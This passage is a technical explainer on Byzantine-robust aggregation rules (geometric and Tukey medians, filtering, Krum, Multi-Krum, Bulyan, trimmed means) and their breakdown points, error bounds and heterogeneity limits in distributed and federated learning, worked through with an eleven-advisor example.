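A collector with many reports can shrink r by first averaging them in groups. Minsker takes the geometric median of the group averages. This also helps when honest errors are skewed, because the averages center on the mean rather than the median. To get a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, he uses about 3.5 · ln(1/δ) groups and shows that the error is below 11 · √(V · ln(1.4/δ)/n), where V is the total variance of a report over all its components. The honest errors need only have a finite variance.

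Grouping reduces the number of corrupt advisors the rule can withstand. A 99% guarantee takes 17 groups, and one corrupt advisor can spoil a whole group, so nine corrupt advisors can break the rule even if there are 1,700 advisors in total. With these constants, the bound is better than the simplest bound for the plain mean only if the collector wants a failure rate below about one in a thousand. Taking the median of each component of the group averages gives a smaller bound unless d is at least 165 for a 90% guarantee or 15,806 for a 99% guarantee.

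### The halfspace median

John Tukey proposed another extension of the median in 1975. A point's depth is the smallest number of reports on one side of any plane through it, counting reports on the plane itself. The halfspace median, also called the Tukey median, is the deepest point, or the average of the deepest points if there are several.

A point with a depth of at least f + 1 lies within the span of the honest reports. If it lay outside, some plane through it would have all the honest reports strictly on one side, leaving at most the f corrupt ones on the other. By a classical theorem of geometry, some point always has a depth of at least n/(d + 1). The halfspace median therefore withstands any f below n/(d + 1) and, unlike the geometric median, stays within the span of the honest reports for all such f.

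With eleven advisors, this guarantee covers three corrupt advisors when d = 2, two when d is 3 or 4, one when d is 5 to 9, and none when d = 10. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) gives a general breakdown point of at least 1/(d + 1), which can be as high as 1/3 if the honest reports are symmetric. It also shows that several rules that discard apparent outliers and average the rest have breakdown points of at most 1/(d + 1).

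The halfspace median has a breakdown point of one half only when reports are single numbers, although Acharya and colleagues write that it reaches one half in any dimension. With two or more components, suppose the honest reports are spread evenly over a ball and a third of all reports are corrupt and sit together at a remote point. That point has a depth of 1/3. Any point in the ball lies on a cut through the ball's center. Each side of that cut contains half of the honest reports, which is 1/3 of the total, and the corrupt reports are on only one side, so the point's depth is at most 1/3. The remote point therefore ties for deepest, and the corrupt advisors can put it as far away as they like.

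This example adds false reports to honest ones. The breakdown point is lower when corrupt advisors replace honest ones, as in the definition used here. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, prove that the Tukey median is then guaranteed a breakdown point of only 1/4 when the honest reports are symmetric and d is at least 3. Their example has four equal groups of reports at the corners of a square in three-dimensional space. The corrupt advisors make up one group and move their corner out of the plane. The four corners now form a pyramid in which every point has a depth of 1/4, and the average of these points rises by a quarter of the moved corner's height. Zhu and colleagues also prove that another rule reaches one half in the same setting. It finds the symmetric distribution that best matches the share of reports in every halfspace, and returns the center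 of that distribution.

The breakdown point of 1/3 depends on a large panel as well as symmetry. Liu, Luo and Zuo prove in *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) that the breakdown point approaches 1/3 as the panel grows if every plane through the center of the honest distribution has equal probability on both sides. Liu, Zuo and Wang point out in *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) that such a limit doesn't show how d affects the breakdown point for a panel of ordinary size.

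The halfspace median's lower breakdown point is partly due to a stronger form of equivariance. The median is affine equivariant, so if the collector rescales components separately, rotates them or mixes them in any reversible linear way, the answer changes in exactly the same way. For example, switching from centimeters to millimeters changes only the units of the answer.

Davies and Gather give an example of how affine equivariance lowers the breakdown point. Suppose a third of the reports are at each corner of a triangle. Affine transformations can swap the corners without changing the set of reports, so an affine equivariant rule must return a point that none of the swaps moves, and the only such point is the average of the corners. If corrupt advisors move one corner a long way, the reports still form a triangle, and the rule must return the average of the new corners. Corrupting a third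 of the reports therefore breaks every such rule, and with d + 1 corners in d dimensions, corrupting 1/(d + 1) of the reports is enough. With eleven advisors and ten components, each advisor is a corner, so an affine equivariant rule that treats all advisors alike is the mean, which one corrupt advisor can break.

In return, the halfspace median's error does not grow with √d. Chen and Tyler (2002), in *The Influence Function and Maximum Bias of Tukey's Median*, derive its maximum bias under Huber's model. For normal errors with the same σ in every direction, it is

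b = σ · Φ⁻¹((1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε)))

for any d of at least 2. The table compares the three rules on a large panel with 100 components.

| Maximum bias, Huber's model, d = 100 | 10% corrupt | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.4σ | 3.2σ | 5.7σ | 9.7σ |
| Geometric median | 1.1σ | 2.6σ | 4.7σ | 8.9σ |
| Halfspace median | 0.28σ | 0.67σ | 1.5σ | no limit |

Chen and Tyler also found that moderate false reports shift the halfspace median more than extreme ones do. At 20% corruption, if all the corrupt advisors report the same point just under 0.67σ from the truth, the median is that point. If they report a point farther away, the median is only 0.34σ from the truth.

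The main obstacle is computation. If n reports with d components each are in general position, every set of d reports defines a different plane. Eleven advisors with five components give 462 planes, which is easy to handle, but 1,000 advisors with ten components give about 2.6 × 10²³. Acharya and colleagues describe the exact computation as NP-hard for three or more components. That result concerns problems in which d can grow, but for any fixed d the running time is polynomial in n, with a power that rises with d.

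### Finding corruption through the variance

Until 2016, a collector of reports with many components had to choose between fast rules whose errors grew with √d and accurate rules that were too slow to use. Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors then found a way around this, as did Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala independently. Both methods use the fact that corrupt advisors who shift the mean must also increase the variance of the reports in some direction.

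Suppose a fraction ε of the reports is corrupt, and the average of the corrupt reports is a distance D from the average of the honest ones. The corrupt reports then shift the overall mean by s = εD. Along the direction of the shift, the distance between the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)D² = (1 − ε)s²/ε to the variance. For 10% corruption and a shift of σ, the added variance is 9σ².

In the earlier example, each corrupt advisor reports one σ too much in each of 100 components. If 10% of a large panel does this, and their reports otherwise vary as honest ones do, the variance of each component is 1.09σ², which hardly stands out. But if the collector adds up the components of each report and divides by 10, the honest results have a variance of σ² and the corrupt ones are 10σ too high. The variance over the whole panel is then 10σ², which is easy to notice.

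The method of Diakonikolas and his co-authors, known as filtering, looks for such directions.

1. Compute the mean of the reports and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest reports would produce, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each report lies from the center along that direction, remove some of the most extreme ones, and start again.

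Because the excess variance comes from the corrupt reports, the removal rule can ensure that the collector discards more corrupt reports than honest ones on average. The method may stop while many corrupt reports remain, but these can't do much harm. If honest reports have variance σ² in every direction, and the collector finds a variance of at most (1 + λ)σ² in every direction, the calculation above gives

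s ≤ σ · √(ε(ε + λ)/(1 − ε)).

When ε and λ are both 10%, the shift is at most 0.15σ, and the bound does not depend on d. This simple bound applies to Huber's model. Corrupters who choose which honest reports to replace can remove the most extreme ones, which lowers the variance of the remaining honest reports and lets the corrupt reports add more. For normal errors, this raises the error to a constant times σε√(ln(1/ε)), still independent of d.

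Lai, Rao and Vempala first discard reports much farther than σ√d from the centre. The remaining corrupt reports can then add a total variance of at most about εdσ², summed over d perpendicular directions. In at least half of the directions, the added variance is at most a small multiple of εσ², so the mean is accurate there. They use the mean for the half with the least variance and repeat the procedure on the other half until one direction is left, for which they take the median. Each of the roughly log₂ d rounds adds an error of about εσ at right angles to the others, so the total error is proportional to εσ√(log d). For a million components, √(log₂ d) is about 4.5, while √d is 1,000.

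These guarantees assume more about the honest reports than the medians' guarantees do. The honest errors must have light tails, as normal errors do, and the collector must know their variance in every direction or be able to estimate it robustly. If the collector knows only that the variance is at most σ², filtering gives an error of order σ√ε. No method can do better in general, because a fraction ε of honest reports may lie σ/√ε from the rest, which is consistent with a variance of σ² and moves the true mean by σ√ε. The collector can't tell whether such reports are honest or corrupt.

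Later work improved the results for normal errors. In 2018, Diakonikolas and the same co-authors removed the factor √(ln(1/ε)) under Huber's model, which brought the error within a constant factor of the best possible. A 2017 paper by Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart gives evidence that a broad class of fast algorithms that use the reports only through averages cannot avoid this factor when corrupters may replace honest reports. Amir-Hossein Bateni, Arshak Minasyan and Arnak Dalalyan (2022) gave a procedure that repeatedly reduces the number of dimensions and has a breakdown point of one half.

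All of these methods need far more reports than a small panel has. The collector needs roughly d/ε² reports, or about 10,000 for 100 components and 10% corruption, to bring the random error down to the level of the corruption. Zhu and colleagues give a requirement of the same order for the halfspace median. With eleven advisors and 100 components, each honest report lies about 10σ from the truth in its own direction. Along that direction, the variance of the eleven reports is about 9σ² even if nobody is corrupt, so a filter would flag every honest advisor as suspect.

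## Krum and other rules for aggregating gradients

Blanchard and colleagues designed a rule called Krum for distributed training, in which many machines share the work of fitting one model. The model has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a cost function measures how badly it performs with any given setting of them. In each round, a server sends the current parameters to n workers. Each worker takes a random batch of training examples and uses it to estimate the gradient, a list of d numbers that gives the direction in which the cost rises fastest. The server combines the estimates V₁, …, Vₙ and moves the parameters x a small step the opposite way,

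xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ),

where γₜ is the size of the step and F is the aggregation rule. The workers are the advisors, and the true gradient is the quantity they estimate. The usual rule is the mean, which a single corrupt worker can set to anything.

### Choosing the report closest to all the others

A natural alternative is to return the report with the smallest total of squared distances to all the others. For any candidate U, this total can be split into two parts,

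Σ‖U − Vᵢ‖² = n‖U − V̄‖² + Σ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖²,

where V̄ is the mean of the reports. The last term is the same for every candidate, so the rule always picks the report closest to the mean. Two colluders defeated this rule in the opening section by reporting 9,091 and 1,000. The report of 1,000 has a total of 72.7 million, and the best honest report, 105, has 81.5 million.

The colluders have this power because squaring lets one very distant report outweigh all the honest ones. With plain distances, the report of 1,000 has a total distance of 16,182 and the honest 102 has 9,908, so the rule returns 102. Xie and colleagues call this rule the medoid and use it as a substitute for the geometric median that takes less computation. Blanchard and colleagues keep the squares but leave the distant reports out of the sum.

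### How Krum works

Krum takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. The server must first choose f, the largest number of corrupt workers it wants to withstand.

1. For each report, compute the squared distances to all the other reports.
2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the report's score.
3. Return the report with the lowest score. If several tie, take the one from the worker with the lowest number.

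With eleven advisors and f = 3, a report's score is the sum of its squared distances to the six nearest other reports. Suppose the three advisors who would have reported 95, 96 and 97 are corrupt and all report 1,000. The eight honest reports run from 98 to 105, and their mean is 101.5. The six reports nearest to 101 are 98, 99, 100, 102, 103 and 104, so its score is 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 28. The score of 102 is also 28, and every other honest report scores more. The six reports nearest to each report of 1,000 are the other two reports of 1,000 and four honest reports about 900 away, so its score is about 3.2 million. Krum returns 101 or 102, depending on how the advisors are numbered.

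If the three corrupt advisors all report 104, Krum returns 104, which is 2.5 above the honest mean. One honest advisor also reports 104, so each of the four matching reports has three neighbors at distance zero. The next three neighbors are 103, 105 and 102, which gives a score of 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The next lowest score is 9, for 103.

The corrupt advisors can do more damage when Krum doesn't select any of their reports. If all three report 106, each of their reports scores 30, but they are close neighbors of the honest report of 105 and lower its score to 17. The next lowest score is 18, for 104, so Krum returns 105, the highest honest report.

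| The three corrupt advisors report | Krum | Trimmed mean, k = 3 | Median | Honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 101 or 102 | 103 | 103 | 101.5 |
| 104 | 104 | 102.8 | 103 | 101.5 |
| 106 | 105 | 103 | 103 | 101.5 |

The extreme reports pull the median and the trimmed mean up to 103, but Krum ignores them. Krum does worse than both when the false reports are close to the honest ones, so corrupt advisors who know the rule would choose false reports near the honest ones.

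Krum is also imprecise when nobody is corrupt. With f = 3 and the honest reports from 95 to 105, the five reports from 98 to 102 all score 28, so Krum may return one that is 2 away from the mean. It loses more precision when reports have many components, because each report is then far from the truth in its own direction, and Krum returns a single report instead of averaging them.

Xie and colleagues tested robust aggregation rules with 20 workers training a small network to recognize handwritten digits. Without corruption, all the rules came close to plain averaging, but Krum and the medoid were the slowest to converge. They then replaced six of the 20 gradients with random noise of standard deviation 200. The geometric median performed as if there were no corrupt workers, while Krum and the medoid did worst among the robust rules.

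### What Krum guarantees

Let g be the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the honest reports are independent draws from one distribution with mean g, and that the expected squared distance of a report from g is dσ². The length s = σ√d is then the total noise of one report. They prove that if 2f + 2 < n, Krum's expected answer lies within η · s of g, where

η² = 2 · [ n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2) ].

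If η · s is also smaller than the length of g, the angle between the expected answer and the gradient is at most α, where sin α = ηs/‖g‖. A small enough step with this answer then lowers the cost on average. A second part of the guarantee limits how much the answer can vary around its average.

The difficult case in the proof is when Krum picks a corrupt report B. The argument has three steps.

1. B's score is no higher than the score of any honest report.
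2. An honest report leaves f + 1 others out of its score, and at least one of these must be honest. Any corrupt report that it does count is therefore no farther away than some honest report, so distances between honest reports limit its whole score.
3. B counts n − f − 2 neighbors, and at most f of them are corrupt. At least n − 2f − 2 are honest, and since B's score is limited, B must be close to them.

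The third step requires n − 2f − 2 to be at least 1, which means 2f + 2 < n. With eleven workers, up to four can therefore be corrupt.

For n = 11 and f = 3, the bracket is 8 + (18 + 63)/3 = 35, so η = √70 ≈ 8.4. The gradient must be at least 8.4 times as long as the total noise in one worker's report. Workers can reduce the noise by using larger batches, since averaging b examples divides it by √b. If the noise from a single example is ten times as long as the gradient, each worker needs more than 7,000 examples per round.

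Xie and colleagues prove guarantees of the same form for three other rules. One of these, the mean around median, averages the n − f values closest to the median in each component. The table shows how many times larger than the total noise the gradient must be with eleven workers.

| Corrupt workers f | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 15.7 | no guarantee |
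| Geometric median | 7.0 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 29.4 |
| Mean around median | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

These are sufficient conditions, and some are crude. The figures for the coordinate-wise median fall as corruption rises, but only because of how the error is bounded. In each component, the median lies between two honest values, so its squared error is at most the sum of all the honest squared errors, which has fewer terms when there are fewer honest workers. Krum's condition is also crude. Even with f = 0, it requires a gradient 4.7 times as long as the noise, and this factor grows with the number of workers. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether a smaller factor is possible.

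A more serious limitation is that the condition fails toward the end of training, because near a minimum of the loss function the gradient shrinks toward zero but the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem as showing that training reaches a region where the gradient has length at most ηs. Inside that region, corrupt workers can use the noise to bias Krum's choice.

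*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) argues that assumptions of this kind often fail in practice. It also defines a variant of Krum that tolerates any f below n/2 and differs only in counting n − f − 1 neighbors instead of n − f − 2. Suppose five of the eleven advisors are corrupt and all report 1,000,000. With f = 5, the original rule counts four neighbors. Each false report has four identical companions, so it scores zero and Krum selects one of them. The variant counts five neighbors, so each false report's score must include the distance to an honest report almost a million away, and the variant selects an honest report instead.

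With eleven advisors, the variant with f = 5 is the same rule as the original Krum with f = 4, since both count five neighbors. The original with f = 4 therefore also keeps its answer near the honest reports when five of them are corrupt, although Blanchard and colleagues' theorem does not cover that case.

### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum averages m reports instead of returning one. In the version that Blanchard and colleagues analyze, the server picks a report with Krum, removes it, and repeats until it has m reports. Their proof requires n − m > 2f + 2, so with eleven workers and f = 3, m can be at most 2. They also suggest computing the scores once and averaging the m reports with the lowest scores, which takes much less computation, but they leave the proof for this version open. Later papers usually use "Multi-Krum" to mean this second version, often with m = n − f, the number of honest workers.

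With eleven advisors, f = 3 and m = 8, Multi-Krum drops the three reports with the highest scores and averages the other eight. If the corrupt advisors all report 1,000, it drops their three reports and returns the honest mean of 101.5. If they all report 104, it keeps their reports, drops the honest 98, 99 and 100, and returns 103.4. If they all report 106, it drops the same three honest reports and returns 104.1. Multi-Krum is closer to the honest mean than Krum in all three cases, but it is worse than the median in the last two.

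Like Krum, Multi-Krum computes the distance between every pair of reports, so its running time grows with n²d. For 1,000 workers, the server computes about half a million distances, each over all d components. The coordinate-wise median takes time roughly proportional to nd.

### Bulyan

Distances add up errors over all components, so a report can be badly wrong in one component and still look close to the others. Suppose each report has a million components with independent errors of size σ, and there are many workers. Two honest reports are then about σ√2,000,000, or 1,414σ, apart. A corrupt worker who sees the honest reports can submit their average, which is only about 1,000σ from each of them, and then add 900σ to a single component. The distance from this report to an honest one is

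√(1,000² + 900²) · σ ≈ 1,345σ,

which is less than the distance between two honest reports. Krum will favor this report, although one of its components is wrong by 900σ. The median of that component would have moved by less than σ if 20% of the workers had been corrupt.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) presents an attack that exploits this weakness and was highly effective on two standard image datasets. The paper's remedy, Bulyan, combines Krum with a check on each component. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes Bulyan as follows.

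1. Use Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f − 2 reports.
2. In each component, find the median of the selected reports, and average the n − 4f − 2 values closest to it.

The first step may select all f corrupt reports, because Krum cannot detect a report that is wrong in a single component. The second step is then safe only if most of the selected reports are honest, so at least 2f + 1 reports must be selected. The first step selects n − 2f − 2 reports, so n − 2f − 2 ≥ 2f + 1, which gives n ≥ 4f + 3.

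The second step drops the 2f selected values farthest from the median in each component. If a corrupt value survives, at least f + 1 honest values are at least as far from the median. The corrupt value is therefore no further off than ordinary honest errors, which are of size σ. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the attackers' leeway shrinks to the order of 1/√d. In their experiments, training with Bulyan converged as if only honest gradients had been used, although the workers needed larger batches.

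Bulyan's drawback is that it tolerates fewer corrupt workers than Krum, 24 out of 100 compared with 48. With 11 workers, it tolerates two. In that case, the first step uses Krum to select five reports and the second keeps one value per component, so Bulyan returns the coordinate-wise median of those five reports.

### Error rates for the median and the trimmed mean

Conditions like Krum's show whether training makes progress, but not how good the final model will be. Yin and colleagues answered the second question in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) for two simpler rules, the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which handle each component of the gradient separately.

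Suppose each of n workers has b training examples, and a fraction ε of the workers is corrupt. For cost functions with a single, sharply defined minimum, the distance between the final parameters and the best ones is, apart from constants and logarithms,

- ε/√b + 1/√(nb) for the trimmed mean, and
- ε/√b + 1/√(nb) + 1/b for the median.

The first term is the effect of corruption. Each worker's average of b examples has a random error proportional to 1/√b, and the corrupt workers can shift the answer by about ε times that much. The second term is the random error that remains even if every worker is honest, since the nb examples contain limited information. The median has an extra term because an average of b skewed examples is itself slightly skewed, which puts its median about 1/b away from its mean.

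With eleven workers, three of them corrupt, and 100 examples each, the terms are 0.027 for corruption, 0.030 for random error and 0.010 for skewness. With 10,000 examples each, they are 0.0027, 0.0030 and 0.0001, so the median's disadvantage nearly disappears. The disadvantage matters when there are many workers with few examples each. With a thousand workers and 100 examples each, the random error is 0.003, about a third of the skewness term of 0.010.

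Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than ε/√b + 1/√(nb), up to constants, so the trimmed mean has the best possible rate. As with the median's maximum bias, adding workers doesn't reduce the corruption term, ε/√b, if the corrupt fraction stays the same, but adding examples per worker does.

These rates are optimal for a fixed number of components, and they assume that the errors in each component are not too skewed or heavy-tailed. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) drops the second assumption. If the collector knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the coordinate-wise rules can have an error of order σ√(εd), where d is the number of components, while the best methods achieve σ√ε. With a million components, the first error is 1,000 times larger. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack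 in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) still uses both coordinate-wise rules because they are simple, fast and accurate when there are few components.

### Comparing rules by their worst case

These guarantees rest on different assumptions, which makes the rules hard to compare. Farhadkhani and colleagues compare them using one number that requires no assumption about how honest errors arise. It is an upper bound on the distance between a rule's answer and the mean of the honest reports, divided by the largest distance between any two honest reports. The table gives their bounds for eleven advisors, three of them corrupt. Minimum diameter averaging averages the n − f reports with the smallest maximum distance between any two of them. For Krum and Multi-Krum, the table uses the variants that count n − f − 1 neighbors.

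| Bound relative to the largest honest distance, n = 11, f = 3 | Single numbers | 32 or more components |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, k = 3 | 0.38 | 2.12 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.69 | 3.89 |
| Minimum diameter averaging | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Geometric median | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Krum | 2.26 | 2.26 |

When each report is a single number, the trimmed mean reaches the lower limit, so no rule can improve on it by this measure. When reports have many components, minimum diameter averaging has the best bound, but the server must compare every group of n − f reports. There are 165 such groups for eleven workers with three corrupt, and more than 10¹³⁹ for 1,000 workers with 100 corrupt.

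Some of the bounds are loose. The median and the geometric median are the same rule for single numbers, yet their bounds are 0.69 and 2.08. A rule's position in the table may therefore depend more on how tight its proven bound is than on how well the rule works.

### The robustness coefficient

The largest distance between two honest reports depends on the two most extreme ones. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use the honest reports' variance instead. For a rule F, let S be any group of n − f reports that might be the honest ones, and let x̄ be the mean of S. The robustness coefficient is

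κ* = max over all reports and all S of ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² / ( (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² ),

where the sum runs over the reports in S, and the maximum is a least upper bound if no list attains it. The square root of κ* is the largest possible error in units of the honest reports' standard deviation. If κ* is 4, for example, the answer can be up to two standard deviations from the honest mean.

No rule has a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). For example, suppose f = 3 and, of eleven advisors, eight report 100 and three report 101. If the eight are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so a rule with a finite coefficient must answer 100. But the honest advisors could also be the three who report 101 and five of those who report 100. Their mean is then 100.375 and their variance is 15/64. The answer of 100 has a squared error of 9/64, so the coefficient must be at least 9/15 = 0.6, which is 3/(11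 − 6).

Bareilles and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum, using the variant that counts n − f − 1 neighbors. For Krum, the upper bound is

κ* ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f),

and the lower bound for odd n is (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1). For Multi-Krum with m = n − f, the upper bound is

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · ( √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) )²,

and the lower bound is 4f/(n − 2f) if n > 3f. For larger f, only the floor is available. With eleven advisors, the bounds are as follows.

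| Robustness coefficient, n = 11 | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 | f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for any rule | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| Krum, at least | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| Krum, at most | 6.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 13.6 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f, at least | 0.44 | 1.14 | 2.40 | 1.33 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f, at most | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 12.3 |

The lower bound for Multi-Krum comes from a case in which the rule discards honest reports and keeps false ones. Suppose three honest advisors report 99, five report 100, and the three corrupt ones report 100.99. The false reports are slightly closer to 100 than the reports of 99 are, so the reports of 99 have the highest scores and Multi-Krum drops them. It returns about 100.37, although the honest mean is 99.625. The squared error is about 2.4 times the honest variance.

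The lower bound for Krum comes from a simpler list, in which six advisors report 100 and five report 101. Krum returns 100, although the honest advisors may include all five who reported 101. The median and the geometric median also return 100 on this list, so the bound applies to them too and is no reason to prefer them to Krum.

Krum's true coefficient is higher than this bound at f = 3. Suppose that, among the eleven advisors, the honest reports run from 98 to 105 and the corrupt ones are all 107.1. With seven neighbors counted, the honest report of 105 has the lowest score, 43.2, so Krum returns it. Its squared error is 3.5² = 12.25 and the honest variance is 5.25, so the ratio is 2.33 instead of 1.67.

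Bareilles and colleagues prove that Multi-Krum's coefficient is finite for every f below n/2. They describe this as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but it is new only for the variance measure, because Farhadkhani and colleagues had already bounded the rule's error relative to the largest distance between honest reports. Bareilles and colleagues also show that averaging more reports improves the guarantee, but only once m, the number averaged, is large enough. With eleven advisors and f = 3, the upper bound stays at Krum's level until m reaches 6.

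The bounds do not establish that Multi-Krum is better than Krum in the worst case. That would require Multi-Krum's upper bound to be below Krum's lower bound, which does not happen for any n and f. At f = 3, Multi-Krum's lower bound is higher than Krum's. Bareilles and colleagues cite experiments in several papers where Multi-Krum did better, but those experiments tested particular attacks, while κ* describes the worst possible attack.

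For single numbers, the upper bounds are also weaker than the median's guarantee of staying within the range of the honest reports. If the honest reports run from 98 to 105, with a standard deviation of 2.29, Krum's bound of 9.3 places its answer within 7.0 of the honest mean, and Multi-Krum's bound of 6.6 places its answer within 5.9. The median of the same panel is always within 3.5 of that mean. The coefficients are more informative for long reports, where the total error of the coordinate-wise median has no such simple limit. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

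## Honest disagreement and repeated rounds

The robustness coefficient κ limits a rule's squared error to κ times the variance of the honest reports. If all workers draw their examples from the same data, that variance is random noise, and larger batches shrink it. In federated learning, many machines train one model together, but each keeps its own data, such as a phone's photos or a hospital's records. One hospital may treat mostly heart patients and another mostly children. Their gradients then differ however large the batches are, and this difference among honest advisors is called heterogeneity.

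When honest advisors' reports differ, a false report can pass for an honest outlier. Suppose eleven advisors each report the price of a typical house in their own town, and the collector wants the average over the honest advisors' towns. Eight advisors report 100 and three report 160. From these reports alone, the collector can't tell whether the right average is 116.4 because all eleven are honest, 100 because the three high reports are false, or 122.5 because three of the advisors who reported 100 are lying.

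As with the earlier list of eight reports of 100 and three of 101, a rule with a finite coefficient for f = 3 must return 100 here, which is 16.4 too low if everyone was honest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) cites a general result that, even with nobody corrupt, the squared error of such a rule can reach at least f/(n − f) times the variance of the reports. For this panel that is 3/8, exactly the ratio in the example.

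In a single round this error is finite, and the limit is still one half. Training is different because the workers' disagreement can grow as the parameters move away from their best values.

### Measuring heterogeneity

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe heterogeneity with two constants, G and B. Let gᵢ be the gradient of honest worker i and g the average of the honest gradients. The condition is that, for every setting of the parameters,

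average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² over the honest workers ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

G reflects how far apart the workers' own best parameters are. Suppose the model has one parameter x and worker i has the cost ½(x − cᵢ)², so its gradient is x − cᵢ. The difference between two workers' gradients then doesn't depend on x. If the best values cᵢ run from 95 to 105, the variance of the gradients is 10 at every x, so G² = 10 and B = 0.

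B is needed when some workers' losses are steeper than others'. Suppose one worker's gradient is x and another's is always 0, because its data contain no information about x. The average gradient is x/2 and the variance is x²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² when x is large enough. The condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 1. Allouah and colleagues use this pair of workers, each holding a single data point, to show that the older assumption of B = 0 fails even for ordinary least-squares regression.

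B can be large. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives a worst-case bound of 2(L/μ − 1) for B², where L is the greatest curvature of the workers' loss functions and μ is the least curvature of their average. If L is five times μ, B² may be as high as 8.

### Why one half is out of reach

Suppose the server's answer differs from g by an error e, and the server takes a step of length 1/L times its answer. The honest workers' average cost then falls by at least

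(‖g‖² − ‖e‖²) / (2L),

so training makes progress as long as the error is shorter than the gradient. The robustness coefficient guarantees that ‖e‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖g‖². If κB² is below 1, the cost therefore keeps falling until ‖g‖² is down to κG²/(1 − κB²). If κB² is 1 or more, the error may be as long as the gradient everywhere, and the guarantee is lost. The smallest coefficient any rule can have is f/(n − 2f), and putting this into κB² < 1 gives

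f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Allouah and colleagues prove that no other method can get past this limit. Their proof divides the workers into three groups, as in this simplified version with eleven workers. Three workers have the gradient x − 100, three have x − 1,100, and the other five always report 0 because their data contain no information about x.

Either group of three may be corrupt. If the workers who favor 1,100 are corrupt, the best x for the honest workers is 100, and if the workers who favor 100 are corrupt, it is 1,100. The server receives the same reports in every round in both cases. The same argument holds if 1,100 is replaced by any other number, so no method can limit its error. The five uninformative workers are honest in both cases, but their reports don't help the server tell the cases apart.

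If each of the three informative honest workers has gradient h, the average over all eight honest workers is 3h/8 and the variance is 15h²/64, which is 5/3 of the squared average. The heterogeneity condition therefore holds with G = 0 and B² = 5/3, and the limit is 1/(2 + 5/3) = 3/11, exactly this panel's corrupt fraction. More generally, if f of n workers are corrupt and f honest workers are informative, the ratio of variance to squared average is (n − 2f)/f, which equals B² exactly when f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

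| B² | Corrupt fraction must be below | Most corrupt workers out of 11 | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5 | 49 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 24 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1 | 9 |

This is also a worst case in that the condition has to hold at every parameter setting, including those that training never reaches. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) takes 1/(2 + B²) as the tight breakdown point and studies how heterogeneity changes from round to round.

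### The error below the limit

With fewer corrupt workers than the limit, Allouah and colleagues prove that the final cost can still exceed the best possible one by at least

(G²/8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f).

More rounds or larger batches do not reduce this floor. With three corrupt workers out of eleven, the last factor is 0.6 at B² = 0, 1.5 at B² = 1 and 6 at B² = 1.5. It grows without limit as B² approaches 5/3. Gradient descent with the smallest possible coefficient would come within a factor of four of the floor.

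Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with the smallest possible coefficient, and a larger coefficient lowers the corrupt fraction a method can withstand. If a rule's coefficient is c times the smallest possible, Gaucher and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches the lowest possible error, up to a constant factor, when the corrupt fraction f/n is below 1/(2 + 2cB²). For c = 3 and B² = 1, this bound is 1/8, compared with 1/3 for an ideal rule.

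Corrupt workers can also slow training down. The guaranteed progress per round is proportional to 1 − κB², so at κB² = ½, training may take twice as many rounds. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether some other method could avoid this slowdown.

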